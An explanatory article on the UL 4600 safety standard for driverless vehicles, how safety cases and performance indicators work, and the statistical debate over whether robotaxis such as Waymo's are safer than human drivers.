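# UL 4600 and the dispute over "positive risk balance" for self-driving cars

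## What is UL 4600, and what must a company show to meet it?

ANSI/UL 4600 is a voluntary American safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, chiefly driverless cars and trucks. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards body, published the first edition in April 2020. To conform, a company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Most of the standard's nearly 300 pages list possible problems that the argument must address. The standard contains no driving test, maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

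Two older standards already covered much of car safety. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or computer. ISO 21448 deals with functional shortcomings, where the equipment works as designed but the car still does something dangerous, for instance because a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Both largely assumed a human driver. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard partly by how easily the driver could regain control of the car, and that rating is hard to interpret when there is no driver. UL's *Intent and key principles* notes that traditional practice relied on a human operator to respond to faults. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, also judge the two older standards insufficient for highly automated driving. They treat UL 4600 and ISO 5083, which concentrates on design and testing,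 as complements to them. A developer can still use the older standards under UL 4600, and most do, since conformity with them counts as evidence.

Driverless operation here means that nobody drives, supervises or stands ready to take over, though a passenger may choose the destination. The vehicle drives itself only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it for. Shrinking the ODD makes the engineering easier, but each exclusion requires another safety argument. In an example from UL (2023), a company that excludes snow must still deal with snow that wasn't forecast. It might argue that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and then show that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the added risk from stopped cars to be acceptable.

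### From the 2019 draft to the third edition

The project began in April 2018, a month after a prototype self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Michael Wagner of the safety firm Edge Case Research gave a talk at a UL event, and UL's Deborah Prince then approached him about writing a standard. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and Wagner's co-founder, became the lead technical contributor. UL released a draft for review in October 2019. A panel of 31 experts from developers, insurers, universities, government and a consumer group worked through hundreds of comments before approving the text. The December 2019 voting version, which UL (2019) allowed Koopman to post online for free, differs only slightly from the first edition.

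The second edition followed in March 2022. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), it revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking, and added a requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand. The third edition, published in March 2023, incorporated trucks, mostly by adding trucking examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL originally expected to revise the document about once a year, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's store still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition.

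### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. Kelly (2003), a York engineer who did much to develop their modern form, described how European regulation had shifted from prescriptive codes to requiring developers and operators to argue that their own systems were acceptably safe. Koopman presents UL 4600 in a similar way, telling Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product." A company may use any sensors and software, but it must explain why the result is safe.

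The explanation starts from a top claim, for example that the vehicle is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver in a named part of Phoenix. The developer breaks this into subclaims about perception, braking, maintenance, remote support and so on, and keeps dividing until each subclaim is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. An argument links each of these claims to its evidence by explaining why the evidence is enough. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for Edge Case Research, phrase the three parts as questions: what does safe mean, why do we think it's safe, and where's the data? The reasoning is inductive, so good evidence makes the top claim more credible but doesn't prove it.

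UL 4600 applies to "the item", which includes more than the vehicle. If safety depends on a cloud service that plans routes or a mechanic who cleans the sensors, the item includes them too.

Many engineers draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with goals (the claims) at the top, strategies (the arguments) beneath them and evidence at the bottom. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) notes that the links in a GSN diagram must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. UL 4600 permits GSN but does not require it. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the standard sets criteria for judging a safety case but lets the company choose its format. In other industries, some companies write safety cases as essays, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in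 Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022).

What UL 4600 adds to this older method is chiefly its lists. Each clause states a requirement, and below it stand "prompt elements", specific matters that the developer has to consider. They run from lightning hitting a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. Each carries one of four grades:

- **Mandatory:** the developer must satisfy the element, with no exceptions.
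- **Required:** the developer may set it aside only where it cannot sensibly apply to the item.
- **Highly recommended:** the developer may depart from it, but must record a reason.
- **Recommended:** the element is advice, and the developer may leave it out without explanation.

Koopman told Mobility Engineering that companies mistakenly assume the long lists mean a lot of work. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," Koopman said, and the lists exist so that nobody misses anything that matters. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects each developer to add hazards specific to its vehicle and its ODD to the lists.

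### A constructed example: giving way at crossings

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that, within its ODD, its vehicle gives way to pedestrians at marked crossings. The company, the claim and the numbers below are invented. Part of the safety case might look like this.

| Subclaim | Why it matters to the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle knows where the crossings are, including temporary ones | It cannot give way at a crossing it has not recognised | Street surveys checked against the map; records of roadworks updates |
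| It detects people on or near a crossing in time to stop | Late detection is as bad as none | Detection results from recorded street scenes, by light, weather, clothing and body size |
| It recognises when someone is about to step out | Waiting until the person is in the road leaves too little distance | Predicted paths compared with the paths people took |
| It can stop short of the crossing from any permitted speed | Detection is useless without braking | Track tests on wet roads and with worn brakes |
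| It slows or stops when a sensor fails or mud covers it | The other subclaims assume working sensors | Tests with deliberately disabled or dirty sensors |

The second row shows why the argument matters as much as the data. If the camera and the laser scanner each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same person 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But fog or an odd posture may cause both to miss someone. If the scanner misses half of the people whom the camera misses, both miss 1 person in 200, which is 50 times as many, even though each sensor's own miss rate is still 1%. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list assuming independence without justification among the common mistakes in these safety cases.

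Test planners vary the things that people notice, such as a child's size or the weather, but a machine-learning system may have learned an accidental link between shirt colour and stepping into the road. A car can also pass a test by luck if its route planner happens to choose a path that misses the pedestrian. Passing a series of pedestrian-crossing tests is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the company can show that the car stopped because it detected the person.

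The company also needs a way to discover whether claims in its safety case are false. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements tied to those claims. Koopman and Kane (2021) defined an SPI more narrowly, as a measured value with a threshold that, when crossed, makes a particular claim false. They class a measurement that has no threshold, or that supports no claim, as an ordinary performance figure. How smoothly the car corners, for example, would usually be an ordinary performance figure.

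For the crossing claim, the company could count the times a vehicle drives through a crossing while a pedestrian has priority. If the safety case allows one such failure per 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, the company should expect about four in 400,000 encounters across the fleet. A count of one or five would not prove that the actual rate differs from the allowed rate. If failures occur independently at the allowed rate, the chance of ten or more is about 0.8%, so the company might set its threshold at ten. If the fleet then logs eleven, the SPI is violated, and the company can no longer rely on the claim that its cars give way as often as the safety case assumed. It has to find the cause and fix the vehicle, the argument or both.

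That count and the number of pedestrians a single camera misses are leading metrics, since they can reveal a problem before a car has hit anyone. Collisions at crossings, which record harm that has already occurred, are a lagging metric. A safety case needs both kinds, because leading metrics give early warning only if they predict harm, and lagging metrics are used to check whether they do.

UL 4600 covers the whole life of the vehicle, including upgrades, so a company must keep its safety case accurate when it updates the software. If it retrains its pedestrian detector, the old detection results no longer apply to the software driving the car. The brake tests may still be valid, but only if the new software does not brake later than the old. The previous version's clean record is a poor substitute for new evidence, so the company has to identify each claim the update affects and decide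 which evidence to collect again.

### Who checks the argument

A company shows conformity through two reviews. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical content of the safety case. In the independent assessment, someone else mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim traces to evidence. Koopman's FAQ and Mobility Engineering both say this assessor can work for the company, though Mobility Engineering reports that Koopman encourages companies to hire a third party.

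UL, the standards body, does not issue a certificate at the end. The company does not have to publish its safety case, or even announce that it conforms. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman said. The assessment report records how far the company has met the requirements but leaves out the contents of the safety case, so even someone who obtained the report could not judge the argument.

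### What the standard leaves out

The largest omission from UL 4600 is a required level of safety. When UL (2020) announced the first edition, it said that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable risk levels. The standard also sets no requirements for the ethics of deciding to release a product. The third edition keeps these limits and classes how much risk society will accept as a legal and policy matter. The developer must therefore find a level of acceptable risk elsewhere and argue that its vehicle meets it. Many in the industry use "positive risk balance", the condition that the vehicle causes no more harm than comparable human driving.

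UL 4600 also doesn't cover road testing with a safety driver, to the extent that the company relies on that driver to prevent crashes. It doesn't cover whether a person can safely drive a car remotely either, though the safety case does cover whether the vehicle responds properly to remote commands. Under UL's text, if a vehicle that should never hand over control tries to do so with three seconds' warning to its passenger, the attempt is a failure, but the standard doesn't address whether three seconds is long enough.

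These gaps are mostly deliberate. In 2020 there was no agreed technology or testing regime for driverless cars, and a fixed test would have favoured some designs over others. But two companies can both conform to the standard while accepting very different levels of risk.

### Which companies use it

Fratrik and Nneji list Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit among the standard's industry supporters in 2020. Supporting the standard is very different from conforming to it, but company statements often don't clearly distinguish the two.

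Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, is the best-known example of a company informed by the standard. Its published Safety Case Framework draws on voluntary standards, government guidance, academic research and its own experience, and Aurora names UL 4600 in its introduction to safety cases as one of the standards that use the concept. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety cases, notes that Aurora provides no evidence for its claims in the public framework and wrote it for outside communication. In June 2026 Edge Case reviewed the underlying evidence, according to a company announcement on Business Wire, but reviewing evidence is not the same as finding that a company conforms to UL 4600.

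Gatik, which makes short-haul deliveries for retailers, comes closer to having been assessed against UL 4600. It calls the standard the foundation of its safety case, and Fleet Maintenance's *Gatik enlists Edge Case Research and TÜV SÜD to assess safety case* (2024) reports that the company hired the two firms to confirm that the case meets the standard. Hiring them does not show that it does. Automotive World reported a successful review by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, but that review covered Gatik's approach to its safety case and measured it against TÜV SÜD's own framework.

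Other companies have used different standards. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. EVMagz reported that the audit was based on an industry consortium's best practice and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for assurance arguments. The Swedish truck company Einride says it develops its technology in accordance with UL 4600, but the outside review it has commissioned covers its procedures for managing safety and does not assess a particular vehicle. In August 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published the method behind its safety case. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautioned that the method reflects the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification.

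A company may conform to UL 4600 without saying so publicly, so the public record could understate how many conform. Outsiders also cannot tell such a company from one that has only read the standard.

### Do safety cases argue toward a chosen conclusion?

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them assume the system is safe before they begin. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people aboard. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that it had missed the key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and people treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

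Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism more generally in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification. In her view, engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She thinks they should instead look for ways the system could become dangerous.

Readers can check the argument in a safety case far more easily than they can notice what is missing from it. UK Ministry of Defence guidance on GSN warns of this problem and adds that a poorly used diagram may give an unrealistic impression of rigour. UL 4600's prompt elements address omissions well because the list of hazards and pitfalls comes from outside the company, so the author cannot simply forget lightning or unforecast snow. But the author still writes the answer to each prompt, and someone convinced that the vehicle is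 safe can find a reason every time why the risk is acceptable.

The assessment rules do less to stop this. The people who examine the technical substance belong to the development team, whose bias worries Leveson. The independent assessor mostly checks that the case is complete and traceable, and a badly reasoned case could be both. An outsider may not solve the problem either. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, for approving work that it had not properly checked. There are also few outsiders in the driverless vehicle field. Edge Case, whose founders started the work on UL 4600, now assesses companies that use it.

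SPIs are the strongest reply because they force the author to write down in advance what would count as being wrong. The Nimrod shows why the choice of indicator matters. Decades of flying without such a loss looked like proof on a lagging metric, but a leading metric would have given more weight to a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in 2004, two years before the fatal fire. Under UL 4600, the developer still chooses the measurements and thresholds, and need not tell anyone outside the company when a vehicle fleet crosses a threshold. SPIs are a good tool for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but a company that only wants a finished document can set thresholds it does not expect to reach. The independent assessor, possibly a colleague, would then have to object.

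## Can a company show that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers?

Positive risk balance (PRB) began as a condition for government approval. The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) gave the transport ministry twenty ethical rules. Under rule 2, the state may license an automated system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Rule 3 makes public authorities responsible for licensing and monitoring these systems. Under the same rule, risks that engineers cannot remove need not prevent approval of a system if its balance of risks is fundamentally positive.

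The industry's version is slightly looser because it accepts a vehicle that only matches human drivers, whereas rule 2 requires a reduction in harm. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that people typically state PRB as a death rate, and argue that it should also cover serious injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage. The most precise form compares harm per mile within the same ODD, one severity at a time. A company that adds the severities together has to decide how many injuries equal a death, and a fleet with fewer injuries but more deaths could rate as safer or less safe than human drivers depending on that choice.

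### Which human driver?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the counties where it operates, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is a sensible way to judge whether robotaxis are safer than current traffic, but it doesn't tell a sober, careful person whether taking a robotaxi home is safer than driving.

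Waymo uses a stricter comparison in simulation, a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger develop. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". In 2022 Waymo ran the model and its own software through reconstructed fatal crashes, in the role of the car that has to react. The NIEON model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo cannot turn NIEON into a crash rate for real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

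The comparison also depends on the car. Koopman and the law professor William Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for safety equipment that hides a computer driver's poor driving. Suppose that people in average cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and that the same people in new cars with automatic emergency braking have 70. If a computer driver in the new cars has 85, it has 15% fewer crashes than people in average cars but 21% more than people in the same new cars.

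Insurance claims suggest that newer cars account for a fairly small part of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Drivers of these newer cars therefore had roughly a fifth fewer claims than average, either because of the cars or because of the people who buy them.

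Location can change the baseline far more. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the human rate in San Francisco's urban area at 1.27 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71, over five times as high. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, and adds an allowance for the injury crashes that people never report, about a third of the total. Both choices are defensible, but a company that chose its baseline after seeing its own crash rate could make its cars look much safer.

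### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States averaged roughly one death per 74 million miles in the early 2020s. If a driverless fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, its chance of driving N miles without a death is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the death rate of a fleet with no deaths in N miles is about 3/N. To bring that bound down to the human rate, the fleet needs to drive 3 × 74 million, or about 222 million, miles without a death.

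One death raises the requirement from 222 million miles to about 351 million, and two raise it to about 466 million, because the multiplier grows from 3.0 to 4.7 and then to 6.3. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 222 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover that distance. At the human death rate they used, human drivers would have about 120 deaths over those miles and the safer fleet about 96. Chance can easily hide a smaller difference.

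A matched local baseline can reduce the number of miles a company needs to show its cars are safer. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the areas they studied, excluding freeways. At that rate of one vehicle per 45 million miles, a company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The rate differs from one death per 74 million miles partly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths, so two cars in one fatal crash count twice. Vehicles are the fairer unit for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo points out that the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed robotaxis per mile makes the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

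Software updates make the mileage total less reliable as evidence. On the strictest view, the count restarts with every release, and no release would stay on the road long enough to accumulate the miles needed. Waymo instead pools all its driverless miles, and notes that most of them are recent because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it could hide a bad update. If Waymo's cars drove another 10 million miles at twice the human injury-crash rate, their cumulative reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 76%.

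The formula also assumes that crashes are independent. That is nearly true for human drivers, but robotaxis share software, so one flaw may cause crashes in many cars in the same week. Suppose each such flaw kills five people before the company can ground the fleet. If no such event occurs in N miles, the upper bound on the event rate is still 3/N, but the bound on the death rate is 15/N, and the required mileage rises from 222 million to 1.1 billion.

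A fleet-wide problem appeared in November 2026, when California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its good results were not evidence of how safely the cars handle freeway construction zones.

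### What Waymo's crash record shows

For crashes in general, the best outside evidence is the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues had to account for very uneven reporting, because until 2025 robotaxi companies had to tell the federal regulator about even trivial contact, whereas people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 736 left after removing duplicates, incidents on private property or under manual driving, and incidents that weren't really crashes. They then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

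Those 64 crashes occurred in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but the evidence for that reduction is weaker because its confidence interval includes no difference.

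Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. As a check, the researchers looked at police involvement, which the federal reports noted in 16% of the crashes they had ruled out and 68% of those they had firmly included. They could not adjust for any differences in where and when the cars drove, because they had no mileage by speed limit or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so its cars may have driven more on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, so its cars may also have driven more at night, when crash rates are higher.

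Waymo's own figures provide much more evidence about injuries. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes.

| Worst outcome in the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
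|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The injury result is strong. Without the allowance for unreported human crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues used a human baseline less than half as high and a narrower definition of a Waymo crash, and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Part of the reduction may arise because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to hurt; 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same.

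The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The 95% upper bound on a count of three is about 7.8, which is still 87% below the expected 58. Waymo includes a crash in this row only after obtaining a police report that confirms its severity, so a late report could raise the count, but five crashes would still be a 91% reduction. The most recent peer-reviewed version of the comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles, found an 85% reduction, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

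Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily. No other company has published enough data to judge. According to IIHS's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the other fleets crash. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, that people might have reported to the police, but without the mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether that is a high or low rate.

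### Do driverless cars save lives?

Koopman's main objection to the industry's statistics is about deaths. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he calls the claim that robotaxis are already saving lives "factually unsupported", because nobody has enough data on the most severe crashes. David Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) also answers that we don't know. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury figures instead of counting them separately.

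News reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos in the five cities before July 2026. *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's compilation, cites an NBC Bay Area report of the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a Tesla was reportedly travelling at about 98 mph. In the second, in Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

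Both crashes belong in the comparison, even though other people seem to have caused them. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes and reached the conclusion in its title. But the human baseline also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so removing blameless crashes only from Waymo's side would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

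Waymo's record of two deaths in 271.3 million miles is far from proving that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, who have about one death per 74 million miles. At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have 3.7 deaths over Waymo's distance, and it would have two or fewer 29% of the time. With two deaths, a fleet would need about 466 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than the human rate.

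The result is much closer with the local baseline. At one vehicle in a fatal crash per 45 million miles, the expected number is six, and Waymo had two. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 6% of the time. The distance needed to meet the test falls to about 285 million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it probably passed that distance during the summer of 2026, and if it had no further fatal crashes in those cities, it has met the test. A third would raise the requirement to about 350 million miles. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another fatal crash in August, when a car knocked a man into a Waymo in Dallas, but Dallas is outside the five cities and its miles are not in the total.

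This baseline is rough, because Teoh and colleagues did not weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives. Still, Koopman's objection is weaker than it was at 50 million miles, when a fleet no safer than human drivers had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes. On the surface streets where they operate, Waymo's cars crash less and injure far fewer people than human drivers do. They probably also kill fewer, but the data prove this only against some reasonable baselines.

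The 95% reduction in serious injuries doesn't necessarily apply to deaths either. If Waymo's three worst crashes include the two fatal ones, as its definition requires, two in three were fatal, while the proportion for human drivers is closer to one in ten. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but a higher proportion of fatal crashes would be plausible. A careful robotaxi can avoid most of the crashes it would have caused, but it can do little about another driver speeding towards it at 98 mph.

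### Positive trust balance

All of this evidence came after Waymo had put its cars on the road. A new company has no such evidence when it decides whether to launch. Koopman and Wagner saw that the problem is circular, because only large-scale driving can show that a fleet is safe enough for large-scale driving. Even extensive testing can miss rare hazards. They describe a company with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulation, and 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that appears on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are fifty such hazards, the recordings will miss about eighteen, and the company's cars will meet one of those eighteen about every 5.4 million miles. If one encounter in ten is fatal, these hazards alone will cause deaths more often than human drivers do.

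Koopman and Wagner propose "positive trust balance", in which a company launches when the evidence it can practicably gather supports a reasonable expectation of safety, even though it cannot yet rule out a bad result. The company also commits to reducing that uncertainty after launch. One of the approach's four parts is validation before launch, which means doing as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable. Another is engineering rigour, which means following established safety standards for conventional software and avoiding known bad practice in machine learning, such as training a system on the data meant to test it.

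The third part, feedback from operation, is the most important for the statistics. The company monitors its safety performance indicators and investigates near misses without waiting for crashes to accumulate. If near misses are much more common than crashes, it can learn about its fleet's safety sooner, and after fewer injuries, than it could from crashes alone. Waymo similarly uses its public crash data to check, after deployment, the judgement it made in its safety case.

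The fourth part is safety culture, and the other three depend on it. A company under pressure to launch could easily use the promise of later updates to excuse a weak first version. Koopman and Wagner expressly forbid this, but outsiders have little way of telling such a company from a careful one before something goes wrong. The approach allows for small pilots, which limit how many people are exposed to a mistake. But Koopman and Wagner set no figure for how uncertain a company may be at launch, or for how many cars it may run before it knows more.

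## Is being safer than human drivers on average enough?

The best argument for accepting a modest improvement is that people will die while everyone waits for a larger one. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars onto the roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The 10% policy usually saved more lives under a wide range of assumptions about how fast the technology would improve and spread, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

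If the United States has 40,000 road deaths a year and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, they prevent about 400 deaths a year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). Once cars that are 90% safer do half of the driving, they prevent 18,000 a year, so reaching that point ten years earlier could save up to 180,000 lives. The argument for deploying cars that are only 10% safer therefore depends on early deployment bringing the better cars sooner. That is plausible, since companies learn from driving, but a bad early crash could set the technology back.

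The 10% threshold is also hard to apply. Kalra's earlier RAND study found that a fleet would need to drive billions of miles to prove even a 20% improvement, so a regulator could easily approve cars that are worse than human drivers. Today's road users would then bear extra risk for the benefit of future ones.

### Koopman and Widen's other conditions

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept positive risk balance (PRB) as necessary but not sufficient. They say a company must also avoid risk transfer, which means shifting harm onto one group of road users even if total harm falls. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The vehicle saves 900 lives overall but puts pedestrians in more danger, including some who may never ride in one.

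Negligent driving is a separate problem, because courts don't excuse a driver who kills someone by running a red light because of a good record. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide," and they want the law to hold manufacturers to the same standard. This is a good argument for making companies pay, and perhaps for prosecuting them, but it doesn't show that the state should keep the fleet off the road, just as a hospital can be liable for a surgeon's mistake and still stay open.

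Koopman and Widen also want companies to count crashes in which someone else is more to blame. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might have twice as many rear-end collisions as a human driver, with the driver behind legally at fault every time. They therefore ask for two comparisons with human drivers, one of the crashes the vehicle causes and one of all its crashes.

Their other conditions are conformity with safety standards, no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour, and attention to ethics and equity. Standards are most useful before launch, when nobody can yet measure the death rate, though UL 4600 sets no level of acceptable risk. Their equity concerns include testing prototypes in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, where injured residents are likely to receive less compensation, and letting a test driver take the blame for a badly run programme. After the fatal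 Uber crash in Tempe, the test driver received probation in a plea deal, while the company faced no criminal charges.

### Ten thousand children

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars replace every human driver in the United States overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But in every one of those 10,000 deaths, a speeding car runs a red light and hits a child on a marked crossing in a school zone. Koopman expects the public to care far more about the children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks people would have good reason to.

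That reaction could arise because the victims are children, because the cars break the law, or because one pattern of driving accounts for every death. The last of these makes the case easier than it looks, since a company could prevent most of the 10,000 deaths by slowing its cars near schools or keeping them away, and still save the 30,000 lives. Leaving such a fault in place would be indefensible however many lives the cars saved overall.

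Suppose instead that nobody can fix the fault, and the only alternative is to bring back human drivers. Parents could still object that the cars have made children less safe, since human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022, fewer than the 10,000 in the thought experiment, and only a small share of them were schoolchildren. That is a serious complaint about who bears the harm, but bringing back human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, including some children. The thought experiment is a good reason to look beyond total deaths, but it doesn't show that a fleet that does badly on another measure must always stay off the road.

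### Separate limits or one score

Koopman later proposed giving each concern its own minimum standard instead of combining them all into one score. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". A vehicle is acceptable if it meets every standard, and further improvement is optional, but doing well on some standards can't make up for failing another.

Koopman's list includes positive risk balance, competent defensive driving, no substantive increase in risk for an identifiable group, and no driving for which a human could lose their licence. It also covers the transport system as a whole, because cheap robotaxis may encourage people to travel more or to give up safer public transport. If robotaxis cause 20% fewer deaths per mile but people travel 30% more miles, deaths rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

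Separate limits can rule out the fleet that would kill fewer people. In an invented example, human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a given distance. Over the same distance, fleet A would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians, and fleet B would kill 50 occupants and 18 pedestrians. Fleet A has the lower total, 50 against 68, but it fails a limit on risk transfer because it kills more pedestrians than human drivers do. Under Koopman's approach, only fleet B is acceptable, although it would kill 18 more people than fleet A. A single score would favour B only if it counted a pedestrian's death as more than 2.5 times as bad as an occupant's.

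Koopman rejects such weights because they let safety gains for one group offset harm to another. But someone has to set the limits too, and a strict limit works like a very large weight. A limit is much easier for the public to check than a formula, since pedestrians can see whether a fleet kills more of them than human drivers do. Koopman's word "substantive" also leaves a regulator some room to accept a fleet that is much safer overall but very slightly worse for one group.

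### What the public will accept

Much of Koopman's argument is a prediction about public opinion, and that prediction could be correct even if the public is unreasonable. He expects people to judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. In another of his examples, deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 40, but all 40 are horrific and no human driver would have caused them. He thinks the industry would be vulnerable even then, though he allows that the benefit might justify the deaths. Such reactions may put a company that ignores them out of business, but they don't make its cars more dangerous.

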